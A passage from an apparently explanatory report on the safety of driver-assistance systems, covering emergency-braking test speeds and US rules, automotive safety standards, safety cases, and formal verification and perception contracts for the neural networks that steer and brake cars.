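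Testers also have to vary the encounters. Ten factors, such as light, speed and road surface, with three settings each, make 59,049 combinations. In T-wise testing, testers pick a small selection in which every combination of settings for any T factors appears at least once. With T = 2, fewer than 20 tests are enough. But the two fatal Ford crashes involved three conditions together (a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness), and a selection that covers every pair could still leave out the combination of all three.

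### Test speeds and crash speeds

The Mach-E's automatic emergency braking did well in rating programmes' tests before those crashes, but only at limited speeds. According to the NTSB, US government and IIHS tests drove cars at a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tests at up to 80 km/h (50 mph). IIHS published a new test in 2025 that goes up to 43 mph.

For each of these speeds, the table shows how wide a stopped car appears in the camera image at the last moment when braking at 1 g can still prevent a collision. The camera and the 1.8-metre-wide car are the same as in the earlier examples.

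| Test or crash | Speed | Stopping distance at 1 g | Width of the stopped car |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government and IIHS tests | 25 mph | 6 m | 283 pixels |
| IIHS test published in 2025 | 43 mph | 19 m | 96 pixels |
| Euro NCAP test | 50 mph | 25 m | 71 pixels |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph | 57 m | 32 pixels |

In the 25 mph test, the stopped car is about nine times as wide in the image as it was at the corresponding moment in San Antonio. A network could pass that test every time and still fail at the greater distance in San Antonio, especially at night. The NTSB was therefore not surprised that the Fords' systems did not respond effectively.

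Euro NCAP's 2024 programme also includes a test that resembles the Philadelphia crash, in which a lead vehicle moves aside and reveals another. Test speeds reach 90 km/h (56 mph), but the revealed vehicle is moving, so radar can distinguish it from a bridge. Euro NCAP has not run this test on a Mach-E.

The US government's ratings are due to become more demanding. In December 2024, NHTSA decided to update its AEB tests and add lane-keeping assist to the programme from model year 2026. NHTSA (2025) then postponed the changes by one model year.

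### The American braking standard

FMVSS 127 is the first US rule to set a minimum performance standard for automatic emergency braking. Congress ordered the rule in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

The rule requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90.1 mph, AEB must activate, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in impact speed. The requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. They are far stricter than the old rating tests.

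The NTSB estimated how such a system could have performed in San Antonio. A car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet (45 metres) before an obstacle to avoid hitting it, if it brakes at 1 g and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force. A car travelling at 74 mph that started braking at the same point would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance always takes the same amount off the square of the speed. A distance that just stops a car from 62 mph takes off 62², so

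impact speed = √(74² − 62²) ≈ 40 mph

At 90 mph, the same formula gives 65 mph. The benefit shrinks quickly above the speed at which the car can stop in time.

The 39 mph figure also assumes earlier braking than the rule requires. A car that recognises the obstacle at 146 feet when travelling at 62 mph would probably recognise it at about the same distance at 74 mph, but it would not have to brake then. In Philadelphia, full braking from the moment the stopped car appeared in the data, 0.4 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed only to about 66 mph, yet it would still have counted as activating. The NTSB calls the benefits above 62 mph speculative.

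### A proposed delay to 2031

Most manufacturers have to comply with FMVSS 127, the US automatic emergency braking rule, by September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, the US government proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031. The change is not final, despite the headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment on the proposal once it appears in the Federal Register. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that the 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the change. A court challenge to the rule is on hold in the meantime.

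NHTSA's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. This is consistent with what Ford told the NTSB about its own system. But when NHTSA first proposed the rule in 2023, it said its research had shown that higher-speed tests were practicable.

The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its risks. A manufacturer could meet the standard by lowering its network's confidence threshold without improving the network, but its cars would then brake more often for bridges and shadows. Extra time could let manufacturers build a better network instead, though a deadline gives them a reason to build one. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic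 Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). The group finds the delay especially hard to understand when the same department is speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. A bill in Congress, the *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would write the 2029 deadline into law.

Nearly all new American cars will have AEB regardless of the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty manufacturers have now kept a voluntary promise to fit it, even on heavy pickups and vans. The delay affects how well the feature works at the speeds and in the darkness of the two Ford crashes.

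A smaller part of the proposal would set procedures to check that AEB can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. Whether these would cover a camera blinded by fog or low sun depends on whether blinding counts as a malfunction when every part of the camera is working.

### Hazards with and without a fault

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. These ratings determine how rigorous the development must be, on a scale from A to D.

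The rating for the driver has a large effect on the hazard's grade. If a fault stops a car from braking for traffic, and severity and frequency have the highest ratings, the hazard gets a B when at least 99% of drivers could prevent the harm, a C when 90% to 99% could, and a D when fewer than 90% could. An optimistic view of drivers therefore lowers the standard the software has to meet, much as it raised the best braking threshold in the earlier example of stopped cars.

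ISO 26262 suits components whose possible failures engineers can list, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, and it needs adapting for machine learning. With ordinary software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and check that their tests have run every line. A neural network has no line of code for recognising a trailer. Its behaviour comes from millions of numbers set in training, and processing a single image can run every line of the program that multiplies them. Engineers therefore learn almost nothing from complete code coverage about which trailers the network will miss.

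ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, and the Ford crashes fit that description well. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers first reduce the known hazards, for example by improving the network or restricting where the feature works. Then they search for unknown ones and argue that few remain. A truck's trailer crossing a highway has been a known hazard since the Williston crash in 2016, though it may have been unknown to some designers before then.

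This suits a camera network much better, but searching for unknown hazards runs into the mileage problem again. If a hazardous situation arises once in 100 million km, a test programme of 10 million km has a 90% chance of missing it. If there are a thousand different situations this rare, the test cars will encounter about 100 of them and miss about 900.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data used for training and testing, and assemble evidence that the component meets its requirements. For a lane-line network, that evidence could include the number of training images that contain snow or faded paint. ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how many such images are enough, because that depends on the network and the road.

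UL 4600 addresses autonomous products as a whole, mainly those without a supervising human driver. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Most Level 2 cars fall outside its intended scope, but the method works for them too.

According to Ghalan and colleagues, all four standards depend on engineers being able to list what might go wrong, and this is hardest for the end-to-end networks that drive best.

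### What a safety case looks like

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this ACC is safe on highways", and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. One might be that the camera recognises a stopped car early enough, and another that the driver responds when it does not. Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. An engineer preparing one for Ford's ACC would have to state that the claim about recognising stopped cars does not apply above the feature's cut-off speed, and then find evidence strong enough to justify relying on the driver and AEB instead.

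Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete example for SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians that uses a neural network. Their requirements replace "detect pedestrians" with measurable limits on the number of pedestrians missed within a given distance, misses across successive frames, the rate of false alarms and the error in position estimates. A separate check rejects images unlike those used in training.

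SMIRK runs only in a simulator, under deliberately simple conditions. Its safety case is evidence that one can be written for a learned component, but very limited evidence that a real car could meet it. Each added type of weather, road or clothing would need its own data and tests.

The strength of a test result in a safety case depends partly on how many separate encounters the images show. Suppose a network finds the pedestrian in all 300 test images. If the images show 300 separate encounters, the miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If they come from ten encounters filmed for 30 frames each, the evidence is closer to ten successes than to 300, and the upper limit on the miss rate is nearer to 26%.

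Ghalan and colleagues stress that mathematical proof can be part of a safety case but cannot replace it. A proof about steering in fog, for instance, does not establish whether the driver will respond to a warning.

### Approval in the United States, Europe and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can test them afterwards and order recalls. FMVSS 127 covers automatic emergency braking, but no federal standard specifies how well adaptive cruise control and lane centering must perceive the road. The guidelines that the NTSB requested in April 2026 would be voluntary.

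European countries require approval before a car goes on sale. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which are essentially Level 2. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents as well as the results of track and road tests. Reviewing the documents allows an assessor to ask about situations that no test includes, although the answer depends on the quality of the manufacturer's own analysis. The manufacturer must also report on safety after the cars are sold.

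China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance takes effect in January 2027. Its 2025 draft also relied on track tests, road tests and requirements for the manufacturer's safety processes.

No rule in these three markets appears to require a mathematical proof about a perception network. Regulators have good reasons to prefer tests. Anyone with a car and a track can repeat one, and a collision with a dummy vehicle is hard to dispute. A planned American rule for driverless cars, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, is also expected to use tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable".

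The kind of proof that Ghalan and colleagues describe also requires the network's structure and trained weights, which carmakers keep secret. A European authority could in principle ask for them during approval. Under the American system, the manufacturer would have to produce the proof itself or give an outside assessor access.

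## Proving bounds on what a network can output

A mathematical proof can cover a whole set of images, including ones that no camera has ever taken, whereas a test covers only the images used in it. An engineer first specifies the set of inputs and a limit on the output. The proof then shows that no input in the set can produce an output beyond that limit.

The proof is very short for the simplified sign reader from the section on speed limits. Its score s favoured "35" over "85" by 2, and each of its 10,000 pixels had a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel may change by up to 0.01, s can fall by at most 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. It therefore stays at 1 or above, and the answer is "35" for every image in the set. Changes of 0.03 were enough to flip the answer, so the claim is false for the larger set that allows them.

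That calculation is easy because the sign reader is a single weighted sum. Real networks have many layers, with a simple nonlinear function after each weighted sum, and these nonlinear functions cause most of the difficulty.

### A network small enough to bound by hand

The most common bent function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Take a network with one input and two units:

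y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 2. Bound propagation carries this range through the network step by step:

1. Since x runs from 0 to 2, x − 1 runs from −1 to 1.
2. ReLU(x) therefore runs from 0 to 2, and ReLU(x − 1) from 0 to 1.
3. Doubling the first range gives 0 to 4. Subtracting the second gives a lowest possible value of 0 − 1 = −1 and a highest of 4 − 0 = 4.

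So y always lies between −1 and 4, but these bounds are loose. For y to reach 4, x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second. Plain interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it treats the x in each term as independent.

Splitting the range at x = 1 and keeping the formulas in terms of x gives exact bounds. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is off, so y = 2x, which runs from 0 to 2. For x from 1 to 2, both units are on, so y = 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1, which runs from 2 to 3. The full output range is therefore 0 to 3. Splitting alone would not be enough, because plain intervals on the upper half still give 1 to 4.

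A large network has too many bends to split at each one. CROWN, a widely used form of bound propagation, instead encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 and at least x − 1. So y is at least 2x − x/2 = 1.5x and at most 2x − (x − 1) = x + 1. Over this interval, 1.5x is at least 0 and x + 1 is at most 3, which gives the exact range of y without any splitting.

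They do so only because the lower line suits this network. The flat line at 0 is also never above ReLU(x − 1), but using it makes the upper limit on y equal to 2x, which reaches 4. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for lines that give tight limits. The limits usually remain somewhat loose, and this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) call a verification method sound if it confirms a claim only when the claim is true, and complete if it confirms every true claim. Bound propagation is sound but, on its own, usually incomplete.

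In the small network, the claim "y never exceeds 3.5" is true, but plain intervals cannot prove it because their upper bound is 4. The claim "y never exceeds 2.5" is false, since x = 2 gives 3. Plain intervals prove neither claim, so a failed proof does not mean the network is unsafe. Verification programs therefore also search for a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the claimed limit. If they find neither a proof nor a counterexample, they return "unknown".

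Loose bounds keep a carmaker from approving some safe networks, which is a nuisance, but unsound bounds are dangerous because the program could approve a network that fails.

### Why exact answers can take too long

A complete method could consider every combination of units being on or off, since the network is a plain weighted sum within each combination. The network above has two units, so it has at most four combinations. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

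Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple claims about ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means a counterexample is quick to check, but a method guaranteed to settle every such claim quickly would also quickly solve a huge family of other hard problems, and nobody has found such a method.

Bounds on a network's output are hard to prove because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each input is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it penalises values in between. For answers a, b and c, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if at least one is yes and 1 if all are no. A network that adds up a term like the first for each input and a term like the second for each rule of the puzzle can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution.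 Proving that its output is always above 0 means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

Verification is often much faster than the worst case because most networks don't encode hard puzzles. *Reluplex* delays deciding whether a unit is on or off for as long as possible, a strategy that the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls promising for larger networks. When the program must decide, it splits the problem into two smaller ones, one for each state of the unit, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes. Current programs combine this splitting with bound propagation.

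Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. They proved, for example, that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original calculations took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs each solved all 186 standard problems on these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

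### The 2026 competition results

Those figures come from an annual contest between verification programs, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on five sets of problems that involve images.

| Network | Size | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
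|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign detector | 100,000 parameters | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Vehicle-distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million parameters | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG16, a general image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

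The traffic-sign classifiers did worst. In each problem, the program must determine whether the network gives a sign the same label when every pixel can change by up to a set amount, between 1 and 15 brightness levels. For 36 of the 45 problems, it found an altered image that changes the label, and it proved none of the remaining nine. The networks still classify 82% to 96% of ordinary test images correctly. Their designers restricted most of the internal numbers to +1 or −1 to save computing power, which is unusual.

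The small object detector did far better, partly because its designers trained it on deliberately altered images. The claim about it is also rather weak, because it requires only that at least one box still identify the same object with enough confidence and, as described, doesn't limit how far the box may move. ACC needs such a limit because an error of one pixel can change the estimated distance to a faraway vehicle by several metres.

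Training a network so that proofs succeed makes it less accurate. On a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, one such network classified 83.5% correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, researchers could also prove that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, classified only 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, so training a carmaker's detector this way might make proofs possible but cause it to miss more cars.

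VGG16 has by far the most parameters in the table, and the winner proved every claim about it. Some of those claims covered changes to only one pixel, though, while others covered changes to all of them. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a claim is to prove, which also depends on the size of the input set and how the designers trained the network.

### Errors in the verification programs

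Verification programs also have bugs, and eight of the 13 competition entrants gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error among more than 3,000 solved problems, and another program had 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers hope to eventually require programs to output proofs that separate software can check.

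Rounding causes a subtler problem. One new set of 50 problems is named after adaptive cruise control, although the organisers have not yet received a description of it. The winner proved 34 of the claims and refuted 16, while two other programs each refuted 17, so at least one claim has both a proof and an accepted counterexample. This is probably because the organisers accept counterexamples that miss the limit by up to 0.0001, a tolerance they allow because computers round numbers while many proofs treat them as exact. Networks that store their numbers in 8 bits, as Choe and colleagues recommend for cars, round much more coarsely, so a proof about the original network would not automatically hold for the compressed version in the car.

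### Nobody can define "an image of a car"

To prove that its network detects every stopped car within 150 metres, a carmaker would first have to define mathematically all the images that show such a car. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and if someone did, the software could use it in place of the network. Researchers call this the specification problem.

The usual substitute is a set of images made by small pixel changes to one photograph, as in most of the competition's image problems. Such sets represent real changes poorly. The dark car in the fog example differs from the road behind it by 100 brightness levels, so if it moves one pixel to the side, the pixels along its edges change by 100 levels. A set that allows that much change in every pixel also contains an image in which the whole car matches the road and can't be seen, so no correct network could report a car for every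 image in the set.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) also note in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel, so they model movement instead. Their method divides a scene into separate objects, lets each one shift or rotate within limits, and computes how bright or dark each pixel can become. They tested it on three simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. A highway has far more objects, which also cast shadows and hide one another.

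Even modelled movements can be too small to matter on the road. One competition set covers camera movement in indoor scenes, and the winner proved 93 of the set's 100 claims. The movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The 0.3-degree tilt that Choe and colleagues warn about is 1,200 times larger than that rotation.

The vehicle-distance problems in the table use a second network to generate the images. It turns a distance and four other numbers into a small picture of a vehicle at that distance, and the program checks whether the estimator's reading is close enough. This is nearer to what ACC needs, but the proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate. Estornell and colleagues point out that sets produced by learned models may leave out things a real camera would capture.

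Engineers also have to choose the limit on the output carefully. Luo and Liu, who verify networks that locate several points on an object, set one joint limit on all the errors instead of a separate limit for each point. This can help in lane centering. If the software places the left lane line 0.3 metres too far left and the right one 0.3 metres too far right, the estimated lane centre is still correct. With a separate limit of 0.1 metres on each line, the network would fail verification even though its steering is fine.

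### Proofs about steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher applied bound propagation to the four end-to-end steering networks described in the section on lane keeping. The networks drove at 20 mph in CARLA, an open driving simulator. Two drove on a highway loop and had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The other two drove on an arterial, a main urban road, and had 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs. On each road, the smaller network learned only from clear images and the larger one from a mixture of clear, fog, night and low-sun images.

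For each of many camera positions along the road, the simulator produced a clear image and a degraded image from exactly the same spot. Ghalan and colleagues then defined every blend of the two:

image at strength s = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

Here s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog, for example). Because s alone controls thousands of pixels, the set of images is much easier to bound than one in which each pixel varies separately. The researchers cut the range of s into 16 pieces, used CROWN to bound the steering on each piece, and kept the worst bound. With only four pieces, the bound for one condition was 1.07 times the tolerance.

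They measured how far the network's steering could move from its steering on the clear image, and averaged this over the lap. The proof succeeded if the average could not exceed the tolerance of 0.84 degrees, even if the strength differed at every position. The arterial had 133 positions, so testing every combination of just ten strengths at each would take 10¹³³ laps. The proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

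The researchers also drove every network for three laps in each condition. As before, the car had 0.67 metres to spare on each side.

| Road | Training images | Condition | Largest distance from centre | Proof succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Highway | Mixed | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
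| Highway | Mixed | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear | Fog | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Night | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear | Low sun | Left the lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

The verdicts matched the driving in all six highway cases and four of the six arterial cases. The most impressive proof showed that the highway network trained only on clear images could handle fog, and the driving confirmed it.

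The two mismatches occur with the arterial network trained on mixed images, which drove cleanly in fog and at night even though the proof failed for both. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed its average past the tolerance. But the researchers found patterns in which the strength changes from one position to the next and the average reaches 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are real counterexamples, so a tighter calculation would not have made the proof succeed. It is less clear whether they matter on a road. Fog does come in patches, but it is unlikely to thicken and thin at exactly the places where each change does the most harm.

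Refusing the fog case was at least prudent. The researchers trained 16 more networks on mixed images for the arterial road and drove them under a stricter standard. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

Such proofs could help with software updates, which undermine the evidence from earlier test drives. After retraining a network, engineers could rerun the calculation on the stored images in minutes.

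### A failure between the test conditions

On the arterial, the network trained on clear images unexpectedly steered worse at some intermediate strengths of fog and low sun than at full strength. In full fog, its average steering error was 0.69 times the tolerance, so it would have passed a proof limited to full fog. At a fog strength of 0.41, the error was 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, the error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. The researchers conclude that the network failed between the conditions a test would normally include.

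However, the car left its lane on every lap in full fog, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. Rejecting the network was correct, but the proof based the rejection on the calculated error in fog of intermediate strength, not in the full fog where the car failed. Ghalan and colleagues plan to test the car in intermediate fog, which would show whether it really performs worse there than in full fog.

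Averaging is one possible reason for the discrepancy. The camera positions are 1.6 seconds of driving apart. Suppose the steering is wrong by five times the tolerance at three consecutive positions in one bend and exactly right at the other 130. The average error is then only 15/133, or 0.11, of the tolerance. But an error of five times the tolerance takes the car out of its lane in 1.85/√5 = 0.83 seconds, and the car takes 3.2 seconds to pass the three positions. The arterial is mostly straight but has tighter bends than the highway, so its average error could easily be low despite a failure of this kind.

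The researchers first tried judging each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over every two or three seconds of driving might be a better compromise, though it would need camera positions much closer together.

The reference point could also explain part of the discrepancy. The calculation compares the network's steering in fog with its steering on clear images. On clear laps of the arterial, this network already strayed up to 0.42 metres from the centre, leaving only 0.25 metres for error caused by fog. A successful proof also does not guarantee a comfortable margin, since the mixed network has one for low sun and still used practically all of the 0.67 metres.

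### How much depends on the researchers' choices

The researchers fitted their 1.85-second allowance to the highway driving, so the perfect agreement there is weaker evidence than it looks, although the highway verdicts would be the same over a wide range of allowances. The arterial road is the fairer test because the researchers did not adjust the allowance for it.

Some arterial results are sensitive to the assumed time T, because the tolerance is proportional to 1/T². With 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the error of 1.01 at a fog strength of 0.41 would fall just below 1. With 1.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time according to research that Ghalan and colleagues cite, the counterexamples of 1.18 and 1.21 would drop to about 0.8, but the 1.87 in low sun would drop only to 1.23.

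A blended image also differs from an image of thinner fog. In the earlier fog formula, the contrast that remains at distance d is e^(−βd). A half-strength blend keeps half of the clear image's contrast at every distance, plus half of the contrast left in full fog. The table compares this with real fog of half the density, again using β = 0.03 per metre for full fog.

| Distance | Contrast in a half-strength blend | Contrast in fog half as dense |
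|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 87% | 86% |
| 50 m | 61% | 47% |
| 100 m | 52% | 22% |

The two are almost identical at close range, so the blends may be good enough for steering at 20 mph, which depends mainly on nearby lane lines. At 100 metres, the blend keeps more than twice as much contrast, so a proof based on blends would be much too optimistic about detecting a distant stopped car.

Ghalan and colleagues have evidence that such differences matter. They first tried a fog formula of this type instead of the simulator's images. Its fog looked reasonably similar to the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to it. Images that look alike to a person can therefore lead a network to steer differently. Nobody has checked whether the simulator's fog affects a network in the same way as real fog.

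"Low sun" is also a misleading name. In the study, it puts the arterial road in deep shadow, with no glare in the camera, so the results don't cover driving into a sunset. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it randomly, which leaves no fixed pair of images to blend.

The proof covers only images taken from fixed camera positions. If a steering error moves the car sideways, its camera takes images that the proof doesn't cover. Covering them requires a proof that includes the controller and the car's motion.

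### How far this is from a production car

The standard version of YOLOv3, the detector that Choe and colleagues adapted for driving, takes images of 416 × 416 pixels. The first of its dozens of layers produces 32 numbers for each pixel, or about 5.5 million in total. That is 54 times the number of ReLUs in the largest CARLA network.

Deeper networks are harder to bound tightly. When Ghalan and colleagues compared networks with the same number of units, the deeper ones had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider. This is one reason they used networks with only five layers. A production network may also work from several frames or cameras at once, which gives the verification program more inputs to cover.

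Using smaller images would make proofs easier and may be acceptable for some tasks. The CARLA highway networks steered with images of 84 × 28 pixels, cropped to the road. Detecting a stopped car requires more detail. At 65 mph, gentle ACC braking has to begin when the car ahead is about 13 pixels wide in the earlier camera's image. If that image is 1,000 pixels wide and engineers shrink it to 52 pixels, the width used by the competition's object detector, the stopped car is less than one pixel wide.

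## Guarantees for perception and controller together

A production detector may be too large for bound propagation, but engineers can still prove that the controller keeps the car safe whenever the errors in the detector's readings stay within a stated limit. Tests then have to establish how often the real errors stay within that limit.

This approach avoids the specification problem. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, point out that a lane is hard to define in pixels, but staying between the lane lines is a simple condition on the car's position. The car also moves smoothly, so an occasional wrong reading may do no harm.

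### Perception contracts

Researchers call such a limit on error a perception contract, a term that *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduced. For each true state of the car, such as its speed and its distance from the lead vehicle, the contract lists the readings that the perception software may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

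- **Conformance:** in every safe state, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the software's actual reading is one of the permitted ones.
- **Correctness:** from every safe state, the controller takes the car to another safe state, whichever permitted reading it receives.

If both conditions hold and the car starts in a safe state, it stays safe at every later step. The set of safe states must exclude any state where the car has not yet crashed but no controller can prevent a crash, such as travelling at 70 mph five metres behind a stopped truck.

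A contract that allows large perception errors is easy for the network to meet, but it is hard to design a controller that tolerates them. A strict contract has the opposite problem.

### How much extra gap an error costs

An ACC car and its lead vehicle are both travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) when the lead vehicle starts braking at 3 metres per second squared and continues until it stops. The ACC car starts braking one second later, at the same rate. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, so the ACC car needs a gap of at least the 25 metres it travels in that second.

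If the contract allows the reported distance to be wrong by up to e metres, the controller can guarantee a true gap of at least 25 metres by keeping the reported gap at 25 + e metres or more. The extra e metres cover the worst case, in which the reading is too long by the full e.

With Shang and Wang's values, the time-gap law already sets a target gap of 34.2 metres at this speed. In steady following, that leaves 9.2 metres to spare, so the contract can allow distance errors up to that size without any change to the controller. If the software reports the lead vehicle's speed as 25 metres per second when it is really 24, the lead vehicle stops in 8.2 metres less than the reported speed implies, which uses up most of that margin.

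A single value of e suits a camera poorly because the error in its distance estimate grows with distance. In the earlier example, a one-pixel error changed the estimate by half a metre at 25 metres and by 8.3 metres at 100 metres. A contract that lets the permitted error grow with distance avoids adding 8.3 metres to every gap.

A larger gap cannot compensate for a vehicle that the network fails to detect, so the contract must also require the network to detect every lead vehicle within a certain range. The proof also depends on assumptions about other drivers. If the lead vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 3, the ACC car needs a gap of 77 metres even with perfect perception.

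### A proof about lane keeping

In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues applied this approach to a simulated electric vehicle on a straight road with lanes 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, estimated the vehicle's cross-track error and heading, and a standard controller steered the vehicle.

The researchers used the safety requirement to derive limits on the network's error. They divided the car's possible positions and headings, up to 1.2 metres and 15 degrees from the ideal, into as many as 160 cells. For each cell, they fitted a formula for the network's typical bias. They then set the cell's limit at the farthest a reading could lie from that typical value before the controller's next step increased the car's combined error in position and heading. They used CBMC, a program that checks C code, to confirm the result for the code of the controller and the car's motion.

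That establishes correctness, but the researchers could only estimate conformance, by running LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images per cell and counting the readings within the limit. In some cells, the share within the limit was above 90%. With a sample of 300, a measured share of 95% gives 90% confidence that the true share is at least 88.8%.

A share of 90% is low for a proof that needs every reading to be within the limit. A camera taking 30 images a second would return about three readings a second outside it. One such reading will rarely push the car out of its lane, but the proof no longer covers what happens next. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against treating the share as a probability of safety, because they sampled positions and lighting evenly, which doesn't match how often they occur in real driving.

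Conformance was worst when the car was centred and pointing straight ahead. The car has no error to begin with there, so almost any wrong reading makes its error grow, and the permitted reading error shrinks to nearly zero. The poor conformance therefore comes from the requirement rather than the network. An earlier version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), also measured the car's error in a different way, and the poor cells then formed a diagonal band instead of a patch around the centre. Requiring only that the car stay within, say, 20 centimetres of the centre would allow larger reading errors.

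Conformance improved when the researchers used smaller cells, and when they tested only two-lane roads instead of a mixture of two-, four- and six-lane roads. A carmaker could use such results to decide where to make a feature available.

### Correcting ACC as it drives

A contract gives the permitted readings for each true state, but a moving car has only the reading. Miao, Darir and Mitra therefore reverse the contract, using software that estimates all the true states that could have produced a reading. The software then gives the controller the riskiest of these states, such as the shortest plausible distance to the lead vehicle.

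To learn the reversed contract, they trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of readings and true states collected from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. This kind of network has a range of values for each parameter instead of a single value. Running it repeatedly on the same reading gives a spread of estimates of the true state, which serves as the set of possible states.

The tests covered ACC with lane keeping in 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With YOLOv8 and LaneNet supplying the readings, it hit the lead vehicle or left its lane in 45, including every scenario with fog and rain. The correction restored safety in 33 of those 45 and added only 2.8% to the completion time on average, so it did not work simply by making the car drive very slowly.

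Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance, because at some point in each the true state lay outside the estimated set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their results also differ sharply between steering controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe | Still unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (modified) | 15 | 6 | 9 |
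| Stanley (modified) | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Simple kinematic | 15 | 15 | 0 |

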